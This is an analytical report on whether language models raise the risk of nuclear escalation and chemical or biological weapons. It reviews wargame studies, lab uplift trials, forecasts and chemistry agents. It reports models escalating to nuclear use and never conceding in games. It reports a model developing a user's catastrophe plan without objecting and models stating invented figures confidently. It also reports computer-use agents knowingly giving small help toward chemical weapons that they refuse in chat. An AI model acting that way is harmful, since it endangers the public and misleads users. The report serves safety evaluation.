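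All five models were above that level. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and one pair of its answers scored 0.73. The researchers then lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a less likely word. This made the OpenAI models less inconsistent, but their answers still differed in more than wording. Even at a temperature of zero, rewording a question produced advice that differed in substance.

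Inconsistent advice is not always dangerous, though. In the GPT-4 pair that scored 0.73, one answer proposed holding talks through the United Nations and withdrawing a damaged ship. The other proposed a closed meeting of the Security Council, a hotline, and money for ship defences. A cautious human adviser might have suggested either. The score shows that an officer who asks once sees only one of many possible answers, but it does not show that any of them would start a war.

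These models are now outdated, so newer studies matter more. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

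Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the game occasionally replaced a player's move with a more violent one to imitate accidents. The models had eight ways to make concessions, from a small gesture to surrender, and never chose any of them. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one.

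Payne's game had winners and losers, and no humans played it for comparison. A model trying to win a game may act very differently from one helping a real military staff. The scenarios also varied with the deadlines, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change. The finding about concessions is harder to dismiss, because it held for all three models in every game.

A much larger study had more reassuring results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 9,514 questions to eight models, five times each, for a total of about 380,000 answers. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models. In the questions about a crisis, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. However, between 8% and 23% of answers, depending on the model, recommended either threatening or using nuclear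 weapons.

Jensen and colleagues asked models single questions with a list of answers, while Payne's models faced an opponent that kept escalating. A model can be restrained when first asked and still take extreme action after 15 rounds of reprisals.

Newer models are not reliably consistent either. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the crisis questions, and on 24% the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. The models chose nuclear options 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, a gap that may partly reflect real differences in doctrine. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

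Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, think users can prevent much of the escalation themselves. They repeated an earlier wargame in which eight simulated countries interact for 14 days, with a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, playing all of them. The average escalation score was 6.37. Lowering the model's temperature almost to zero cut it to 3.33. Telling the model to think about ways of calming the situation before it acted cut it to 2.76, a fall of 57%, and the countries stopped using nuclear weapons. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

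Their result shows that 50 words of instruction can greatly change a model's behaviour, but it comes from one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims, which matters because a country can avoid escalation by conceding everything. Short instructions can also make a model more aggressive. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and the option of a nuclear strike raised the rate at which DeepSeek chose nuclear options by 8.3 percentage points. Whoever writes the standing instructions for a military model therefore has some influence over every recommendation it makes.

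Most of the experiments have been about nuclear weapons, so they tell us little about chemical or biological ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is no way to verify that an advanced model will not recommend a catastrophic escalation, and that similar behaviour with chemical or biological weapons "would not be surprising". The second claim may be right, but it is a guess. Limiting models to summaries avoids only part of the problem, because a leader who reads that a chemical attack is "confirmed" is already under pressure to respond.

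### When defence looks like attack

The treaties allow protective research, which is often hard to distinguish from weapons research. A team developing a vaccine may grow the disease organism, study how it harms the body and test whether new strains escape the vaccine. A weapons programme could want the same staff, equipment and results for a different purpose, which outsiders cannot see.

Alison Tamasi, of the Army agency responsible for countering weapons of mass destruction, told Vincent that the biodefence strategy has no offensive angle. There is no particular reason to doubt her, but a foreign intelligence analyst would also consider other American statements and activities. Army officials said the Pentagon would soon announce a "biodeterrent posture", which could mean either defences good enough to make an attack pointless or a threat of punishment. The Pentagon official responsible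 for chemical and biological defence has agreed to develop treatments and diagnostics with the National Institutes of Health, a civilian agency. *CPE CBRND Medical Readiness and Response Network Protects the Joint Force* (Burkhalter, 2026) describes a military programme that obtains data on biological threats from partner countries. Each of these steps is reasonable for a defender, but an American analyst would probably be worried if China took all of them.

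Even sincere assurances from researchers may not convince a rival government that remembers Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, because the researchers may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites the account of Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, that scientists there learned the real purpose of their work only after they were promoted to an inner circle.

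AI could deepen this suspicion. It moves some of the work from laboratories to computers, where satellites and visiting scientists have less to see. It shortens the time between studying a threat and having a product, so a rival has less time to work out what a programme is for. An army that can vaccinate its soldiers within weeks also has less reason to fear infecting them if it uses a disease as a weapon, so a rival might see a very good defence as preparation for an attack.

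It is unclear how much of this has happened. Driscoll writes in the foreword that America's adversaries see biological agents as tools for disrupting its supply lines and mobilisation, but this is a statement of belief. News reports can also exaggerate suspicions, as the Washington Times did when it overstated the State Department's judgement on China. A language model that summarised the newspaper's account instead of the original would repeat the mistake.

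Some defensive uses should cause less alarm than others. A system that counts fevers at army clinics gives a rival little reason to worry, and the army could share its warnings with other countries. An AI agent that predicts which changes to a virus would defeat a vaccine would help an attacker as much as a defender. Armed forces could start with disease surveillance, training and literature searches, and expect to explain themselves much more fully when they move on to design.

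## Do language models help in the laboratory or only on paper?

A model's advice matters only if it changes what its users achieve, whether they are attackers, state scientists or an army vaccine team. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to use either a model or only the internet. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a large difference between their results probably comes from the model.

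The best-known early trials, which RAND and OpenAI published in 2024, tested only written work, and neither found a statistically significant benefit. RAND's participants used models that sometimes refused to answer, while OpenAI supplied a research version with fewer refusals. With GPT-4, biology PhDs' answers scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on OpenAI's ten-point scale, and students' answers scored 0.25 points higher. Chance could explain both gains, though they fit the view that trained people benefit more.

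### The Active Site trial

The largest laboratory trial so far took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research nonprofit, recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks' practical experience of the relevant work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that most participants were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects. Many of these beginners knew more biology than an ordinary member of the public.

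All participants had four hours of training in using a language model before they were randomly split into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which reduced the chance that blocked answers would make them look less capable than they were. The other 76 participants could use the internet, but with every known AI tool blocked. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, four hours a day and five days a week.

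Staff told the participants what to produce but not how, and nobody could ask a human expert for help. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had made them. Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure of success in advance, so they could not pick a more favourable one afterwards.

The researchers called three of the trial's five tasks the core tasks. Together, these three stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial was harmless.

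| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The main measure was success at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models managed it, and five of the 76 without. The uplift was therefore

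(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79.

The observed ratio of 0.79 corresponds to a slightly lower success rate with the models, but two more successes in the model group would have raised it to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore does not rule out that models halved or doubled a novice's chances of success.

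### How many people a clear answer would need

Hong and colleagues had expected far more participants to succeed. They assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core tasks, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a gap that large. The work was much harder for beginners than their advisers and pilot tests had suggested.

A standard formula gives the number of people each group needs:

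*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the success rates without and with the model. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting an effect that does not exist, and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of detecting a real one. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need about 320 people, more than four times as many as the trial had. Even detecting a tripling would take about 100 per group.

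The researchers' own calculation is similar. If models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. "No significant difference" is a fair description of the result, but it does not prove that models do not help beginners.

The results for individual tasks are a little more informative because more people succeeded at some of them. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. This difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*P* = 0.059), even on a lenient test that looks only for improvement. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But excluding those who left early weakens the protection against bias that random assignment provides. The model group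 also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Of the beginners who had no model and no teacher, 55% learned to grow cells within eight weeks. Growing cells is a standard example of tacit knowledge, the skill behind the biologists' remark that their cells look happy. The result supports the claim by Jia and colleagues that people can learn foundational techniques alone, and Hong and colleagues say that it challenges their own assumption about how hard the task would be. Because the success rate without a model was already 55%, a model could not have doubled it.

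The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between participants. The estimated uplift on a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability that language models helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial had ended, so it is weaker evidence than the measure they had registered. It is still the best single estimate available for mid-2025, and it suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely.

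Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so an early lead carries over to later steps. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

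Partial progress could mean that more people with models would have finished with more time. It could also mean that models help people reach a final obstacle sooner, but that it still stops them. In the DNA task, the model group led at every step except the last.

Participants with models sent 23 prompts a day on average, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the group with models came to see them as less helpful, while the group without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

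Two out of five people in the model group never uploaded a picture, although models can often diagnose a problem from one. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, according to Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. If so, the trial understates what a practised user could do. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, were no better at growing cells.

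The experiment was easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a working laboratory and all their supplies, they did the tasks separately, and the researchers had simplified some of them. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that the harmless virus is generally considered easier to make than influenza. But participants had only about 156 hours and could not study at home, whereas a determined attacker could keep working for a year.

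The Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models, helped pay for the trial, but funders had no authority over the design. The advisory board included a representative of the Forum and Kathleen Vogel, one of the sceptics. The blind judging and advance registration are better reasons to trust the result than the board's mix of views.

### Larger gains on computer tasks

The company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran a trial with models of about the same age and got a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 people with little biological experience problems from eight benchmarks. The participants did all the work on a computer and had up to 13 hours for the longest problems.

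Ten participants had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single long task under just one of these conditions. People with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for those with only the internet and 22.2% for expert virologists. On a similar test about human pathogens they scored 41.3%, compared with 10.4% for those with only the internet and 31.0% for experts.

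Zhang and colleagues sum this up by saying that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, but the interval given with that figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for the odds ratio, not the ratio of accuracies. After statistical adjustment, models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high. The odds of a right answer rose nearly fourfold, from about 5:95 to about 17:83.

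A comparison of the two trials should therefore use the same measure for both. The cell-growing result, a ratio of 1.25 in success rates, is about 1.8 as a ratio of odds. The gain on a computer is still much larger, but by less than a comparison of 4.16 with 1.25 suggests.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* compares the two trials and infers that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is probably right, but the trials also differed in their participants, length and tasks, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to the laboratory work itself. Both results could be correct for at least three reasons.

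In a test taken on a computer, a participant can score full marks by copying what the model writes, without understanding it. Yet novices using models often did worse than the models did alone. On a test of routine molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%, so the novices were discarding good answers. In a laboratory, somebody has to act on the answer, and a person who cannot recognise good advice on a screen will probably not carry it out well.

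Time also helps people without a model, and the internet group in the laboratory had eight weeks to find what a chatbot might have told them on the first day. The one exception in the computer study, a long virology problem, suggests how much this could matter. The researchers gave all participants the scientific paper on which the answer depended, and the internet group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%, which is no real difference. Zhang and colleagues think a model would have helped participants find the paper, so supplying it removed that advantage. However, they accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to answer, so this result is weak evidence.

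The remaining reason is that people who can plan only with a model's help may be more likely to fail in the laboratory. Suppose that, of 100 people without a model, ten produce a sound plan and five of those succeed in the laboratory. With a model, 30 produce a sound plan. Five of the original ten still succeed, but only one of the other 20 does. The uplift is 3 for planning (30 ÷ 10) and 1.2 for the whole project (6 ÷ 5).

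### What the laboratory notebooks showed

Checking the same people's work on paper and in practice is a cleaner way to separate the two. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND did this in November 2026 for part of the Active Site trial. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the model group's notebooks and conversations.

They began with the DNA task. Before any practical work, participants had to work out which of the supplied pieces would fit together and which method would join them. This step requires no manual skill, and a language model should in principle be good at it.

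Sixty people in the model group requested materials, and in the original data Hong and colleagues recorded 56 of them as having requested the correct ones. Only 12 finished the task, which suggested that the other 44 had known what to do but failed at the laboratory work.

The notebooks were evidence against that conclusion. Many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, but had then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues looked at each person's last attempt and found that 27 had used a wrong combination and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had been in a position to succeed, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% that the original count implied.

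Of the 44 failures that had looked like poor bench work, 27 came from people whose last attempt would have failed however skilled they were. Incorrect advice from the models helps explain why. Rodriguez and colleagues found it frequently in the conversations, including several mistakes that ruined the work that followed. They report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. The older models were also much worse than the newer ones at handling badly written questions, which beginners tend to ask.

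This weakens the sceptics' case. Choosing the right pieces requires knowledge that people can write down, and current models evidently have it. If a trial fails because its models were wrong about something that newer models get right, its result is weak evidence of a permanent barrier.

Practical skill still mattered a lot, however, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable approach failed. Their 41% success rate may also overstate how well the rest of the group would have done, because people who chose correctly were perhaps more careful in general. On the generous assumption that all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished the task. That is 32% of the model group, twice as many as actually finished. They would still have had to complete the other core tasks, and only 18% of the group produced the virus.

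The models' wrong answers are a good explanation for why models didn't help with this task, but they don't explain why most people in both groups failed. The internet group had no model, and 18% of its members succeeded, about the same as in the model group.

Even if a newer model answers an old question correctly, a novice using it may still fail, because the novice has to ask the question, believe the answer and use the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say only that future trials "could find greater uplift". SecureBio has long argued that models help novices, and Mak also worked on its essay about the myth of tacit knowledge. But the count comes from what participants wrote down at the time, so it depends less on the analysts' opinions than most of the evidence in this debate does.

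### Ten people in Los Alamos

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, gave a result more favorable to models. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to complete a common three-day task with harmless bacteria. All ten had the internet, and five also had ChatGPT o1.

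Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If four of the ten would have succeeded with or without ChatGPT, random assignment would put at least three of those four in the ChatGPT group about 26% of the time. After a second attempt, the ChatGPT group had four successes. For the group without ChatGPT, the paper reports three successes but describes only two.

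Even these numbers are hard to interpret, because an expert helped participants in both groups continue when they got stuck. They therefore had the kind of human teacher whose absence the sceptics consider decisive. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the work as a pilot and do not claim to have measured the size of the uplift.

The researchers' observations are more useful than their totals. In early sessions they used a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice, expecting beginners to prefer it. People found it distracting, and it repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on machines that had none. The text-only model avoided that problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down. A written test would miss both problems because they arose when people used the advice with particular equipment.

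### Trials with experts

No laboratory trial with trained biologists appears to have been published, so the evidence about experts still comes from written plans. Most of this evidence is in system cards, where AI companies describe their tests of a new model.

In 2026, Anthropic published such a trial in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhDs but no experience of weapons or defence work had 16 hours to write a complete plan for a difficult virology task that other scientists had already published. Graders checked each plan for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

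The plans written by the 12 people who used Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, and Anthropic reports that they were significantly better than those of the six people with only the internet. No plan was complete. The best had two critical failures, and all but two had at least four. Anthropic had decided to treat an average below 1.8 as a sign of notable capability.

A plan with four fatal errors still fails, as does one with seven, so fewer errors on average does not yet mean more success. But it does leave fewer errors to correct, and a trained biologist with a laboratory could find some of them by trying the plan out. Uplift on such a test may therefore help an expert more than a novice, who would not know which steps had gone wrong.

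Results from groups of this size are noisy, as the comparison between models shows. Users of Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 critical failures, while users of the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 in an earlier trial. The newer model is unlikely to have been worse at biology. Some of the difference may be due to scheduling, since the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days and the Opus 4.6 group had three. Mythos Preview, working alone as an AI agent, averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the PhDs who used it.

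Anthropic also gave ten PhD biologists the model and asked them to plan a biological catastrophe. The exercise could not measure uplift because no comparison group worked without the model. The graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. They also noticed that the model would develop a user's unworkable idea in detail without objecting, which could lead a specialist to lose months on it.

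More than a dozen experts separately tested the same model and typically judged that it saved them meaningful time. Several said it helped most with subjects they knew least about. One of them pointed out that this might be an illusion, since people are bad at noticing errors outside their own field.

Anthropic concluded that a version of the later Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below its threshold for help with novel weapons, but called that decision much less clear than for earlier models. The conclusion about uplift is a judgement based on several kinds of test, and no trial has measured how much faster or better such actors would work with the model.

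### Two models and no control group

Company trials with novices are also small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic compared people using Claude with people using only the internet. Groups of eight to ten had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no human trials for six other developers, evidently leaving out OpenAI's 2024 study.

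In November 2026 the AI company Reflection described a trial it had run before releasing Beam, an open-weight model. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. The trial had no comparison group that used only the internet.

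The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but eight of the ten Kimi users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. One Kimi user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices "material bio uplift", but the trial cannot support that because it had no group without a model. It can test whether Beam helps more than a model that people can already download, and Beam does not seem to, as far as 20 people can show. Refusals may partly explain this. On a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biological requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%.

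A model can do very well on an exam and still be of little use to a beginner, even on paper. Beam scored 61% on the test about human pathogens, on which experts score about 31%, but nine of its ten users scored zero on their plans.

The person who scored 56 is harder to dismiss than Reflection's conclusion implies, because the most successful user matters when the concern is a rare attacker, and an average or median hides that person's result. But one such result among 20 people is too little to show whether the high score was due to the model or to the participant's unusual ability.

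### What forecasters had predicted

Before the Active Site results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks, for the superforecasters, the virologists and all 77 people together. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

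| | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people expected models to help a good deal, and most also expected beginners to do better than they did. The virologists' predictions were the least accurate on both points. People who do this work every day had apparently forgotten how hard it is to start, as the theory of tacit knowledge would predict. SecureBio's estimates of how quickly novices learn may have the same flaw, since they also come from experienced scientists.

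However, the virologists were less wrong about uplift than the table suggests. Their medians imply that models would multiply the success rate by about 1.33, close to the pooled estimate of 1.42, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. There were only 17 virologists, so this may be luck.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later they told the forecasters the trial's results and asked again. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

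That is a small change for a result that surprised nearly everyone, but it is probably about right, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling. Most of the forecasters' uncertainty also concerned things the trial did not test, such as how many people want to cause an outbreak.

The forecasters expect slow improvement, with a median prediction that 7% of the model group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. The 7% figure now looks low. Parry and colleagues note that models have improved on benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected, and the forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many of the failures in the DNA task began with a wrong choice.

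### The trial that would settle the matter

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to define exactly what their trial measures. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the phrase "human uplift study" and instead naming the AI system, the outcome, the people and the alternative to which the system is compared. Much of the disagreement about whether language models help novices comes from comparing trials that differ in all four.

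The most informative study of novices would compare three groups doing the same harmless tasks as the Active Site participants. The first group would have only the internet, the second the internet and the best current models without safeguards, and the third the internet and a correct written plan from an expert, but no model.

The group with the written plan is important because it separates the effect of information from that of skill. If this group failed about as often as the group with only the internet, the sceptics would be right that knowing what to do is not the obstacle. If it did much better, lack of information would be a real barrier, and the model group's results would show how much of that information a model can supply. If the model group did better than the group with the expert's plan, the model would be providing help that a document cannot, such as advice on how to recover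 from a mistake.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Before the practical work began, the organisers could give the right materials to anyone who had chosen the wrong ones. Researchers would then see how everyone performs at the bench, not only those who had planned well.

The main difficulty is the number of participants. At the 2025 success rates, the trial would need three groups of 320, or 960 people. That number falls quickly if more beginners succeed. If a longer trial raised the internet group's success rate to 20%, about 80 people per group, or 240 in all, would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate. But the tasks must not become too easy, because once most people succeed without a model, there is little room for one to help.

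Righetti puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 240 participants would cost about $3 million and one with 960 about $12 million. A longer trial would cost more per person, but METR says most of the costs are fixed, so a larger one might cost less per person. Righetti thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. The first trial took four people more than a year, and he would like to see one every six months because models change faster than trial results can be reported.

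Large-scale recruitment is possible, at least outside the laboratory. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared a pre-release model with the internet. Researchers invited more than 7,000 people to take part and ended up with 527 usable teams across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Recruiting hundreds of people for months of laboratory work would be harder.

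Even a perfect trial with novices would not show whether states and specialists gain the most. Answering that would take a separate trial with trained biologists, who are scarcer and more expensive, and a task hard enough that some of them fail without help. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such trials now. They could begin with harmless problems outside the participants' specialties, where a model's knowledge of neighbouring fields ought to help most and experts are least able to spot its mistakes.

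## Does the chemical danger match the biological one?

Most trials of whether language models help people have focused on biology, and the American security officials who took part in the 2026 survey were also more worried about biology than chemistry. Yet terrorists and armies have used chemical weapons far more often than biological ones. The two kinds of weapon present different obstacles, so equally good advice on both would not increase the danger equally.

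### How the harm grows

The harm from a chemical attack depends on how much of the substance the attackers make and how much of it reaches people. Roughly,

harm = quantity made × share that reaches people × harm per unit.

Attackers who want ten times as many victims need about ten times as much material, or a much better means of delivery. More material requires more purchases and more space, which gives others more chances to notice.

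A contagious pathogen reproduces and spreads from person to person. If a release infects ten people and each case infects *R* others, the *n*th round of spread produces 10 × *R*ⁿ new cases. When *R* is 2, the tenth round produces 10,240 new cases without any further action by the attacker. When *R* is 0.9, the outbreak dies out after a total of about 100 cases (10 ÷ (1 − 0.9)). Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but they can still infect far more people than the attacker could have reached directly.

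The worst case for a contagious pathogen is worse than for a chemical weapon, but this is not true of every biological weapon. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person and toxins never do, so weapons made from them have much the same limits as chemical ones.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives priority to pathogens that could cause a pandemic. It argues that a group would probably need many smaller chemical attacks to cause a catastrophe, which would give the authorities time to stop it. If a group needs 20 attacks and the police have a 20% chance of catching it after each one, its chance of carrying out all 20 is 0.8¹⁹, or about 1.4%. The argument is weaker for a state, which doesn't have to evade the police.

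### Inspections and the record of attacks

Governments control many chemical precursors, and the OPCW inspects declared sites, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Limits on quantity also work better in chemistry, because nobody can grow a large supply of a chemical from a small sample. But routine inspections would not cover a small group's undeclared workshop, so suppliers and customs officers are more likely than inspectors to stop such a group.

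Inspections have not ended state programmes either. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were the last stockpile that any state had declared. Yet Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies that several states probably still have offensive biological and chemical programmes.

Islamic State alone carried out dozens of chemical attacks, while fatal bioterrorism has been very rare. If Richard Danzig is right that a recipe is enough for a trained chemist but not for a biologist, written advice from a language model might lead to more successful chemical attacks than biological ones, even if each chemical attack did less harm.

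People can therefore agree on the facts and still rank the dangers differently. Suppose, for illustration, that each year there is a 10% chance of a chemical attack that kills 50 people and a one in 10,000 chance of an engineered epidemic that kills a million. Over ten years, the chance of at least one chemical attack is about 65%, and the chance of the epidemic is about 0.1%. But the expected deaths per year are 5 from the chemical attack and 100 from the epidemic. A police force would reasonably prepare for the chemical attack, while a government deciding what AI companies may release would worry more about the epidemic.

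### The 2022 toxicity experiment

The best-known experiment on AI and chemical weapons used a drug-discovery company's software, not a language model. A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons had asked the company to look into how people might misuse the software. Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and two colleagues published the result in 2022.

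The company's drug-design program proposes molecules and normally gives lower scores to those it predicts will be toxic. For the experiment, the researchers rewarded predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, the program proposed about 40,000 molecules. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new.

The software only proposed molecules on a computer. The researchers made none of them and did not work out how anyone could make them. Chaudhry and Klein (2024) are therefore wrong to write, in the Future of Life Institute policy brief *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*, that the software managed to "find 40,000 toxins" and that such systems could generate "thousands of novel chemical weapons".

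Many of the predictions may also have been wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that one molecule in 1,000 is as poisonous as a chemical weapon, and that a program flags 90% of those but also 1% of the rest. Out of a million molecules, it would flag 900 correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 8% of the flagged molecules would be that poisonous. A program that searches for toxic molecules should find a higher proportion of them than random sampling would, but selecting for high scores also tends to pick out molecules whose toxicity the program has overestimated.

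A group with a correct prediction would still have to produce the weapon and deliver it. A group that could do both could already choose from weapons that chemists have known about for decades, so most attackers are not held back by a shortage of poisons.

A state might have more use for a new compound. Chaudhry and Klein point out that most of the new molecules were not on any government watch list, and that defenders might have no treatment for a poison they had never seen. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still ban using such a compound as a weapon.

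Lentzos later wrote the part on biological weapons in *Artificial Intelligence, Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (Reinhold, Hoffberger-Pippan and colleagues, 2025), a European review of AI and arms control. According to the review's summary, her part stresses the need for a "nuanced and evidence-based understanding" of the risks. The 2022 result should be read with the same care. It showed that software built to avoid poisons can also look for them, but it did not test whether anyone could turn what it found into weapons.

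### From early AI agents to current models

Language models began to run chemistry experiments soon afterwards. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University connected GPT-4 to search tools and laboratory robots. Their system, Coscientist, planned and carried out some well-known reactions. In 2024, another team published ChemCrow, which gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry programs because the model often made mistakes with molecules on its own. ChemCrow planned the production of an insect repellent, which a robotic laboratory then made.

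Both systems turned a written request into a physical product, but only after experts had built and stocked the laboratory. They are now outdated because they used GPT-4, which is far behind current models.

Models from 2026 need much less help with the chemistry itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model leads on most of the company's life-science benchmarks, including one in organic chemistry.

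Experts who tested the earlier Claude Mythos 5 for Anthropic in June found it good at following established procedures and correcting known faults. They rated its help at or near a specialist's level, which was higher than the typical rating in biology.

They also found errors in arithmetic, mistakes in the notation for molecules and different answers to the same question. The model gave invented numbers as confidently as numbers it had looked up, and the only way to tell them apart was to recalculate them. In chemistry, using a wrong figure can injure the person at the bench. Carrying out the model's general instructions for larger-scale production still required a trained chemist. Anthropic says users with more expertise got more out of the model, which supports the view that specialists gain the most.

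### Small help in computer-use tests

In the February report, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were both more open to misuse when tested as AI agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. In some cases they were "knowingly supporting—in small ways—efforts toward chemical weapon development" and other serious crimes.

This finding concerns the model's willingness to help, not uplift. A model can agree to a task that any search engine could do, and Anthropic did not say how often the model helped or what the help consisted of. The assessment also left out the separate classifiers that guard the public product. Still, a model that refuses a request in conversation may help with part of the same project when it is presented as a routine task on a screen. Developers therefore need to test refusals in every form in which they sell a model.

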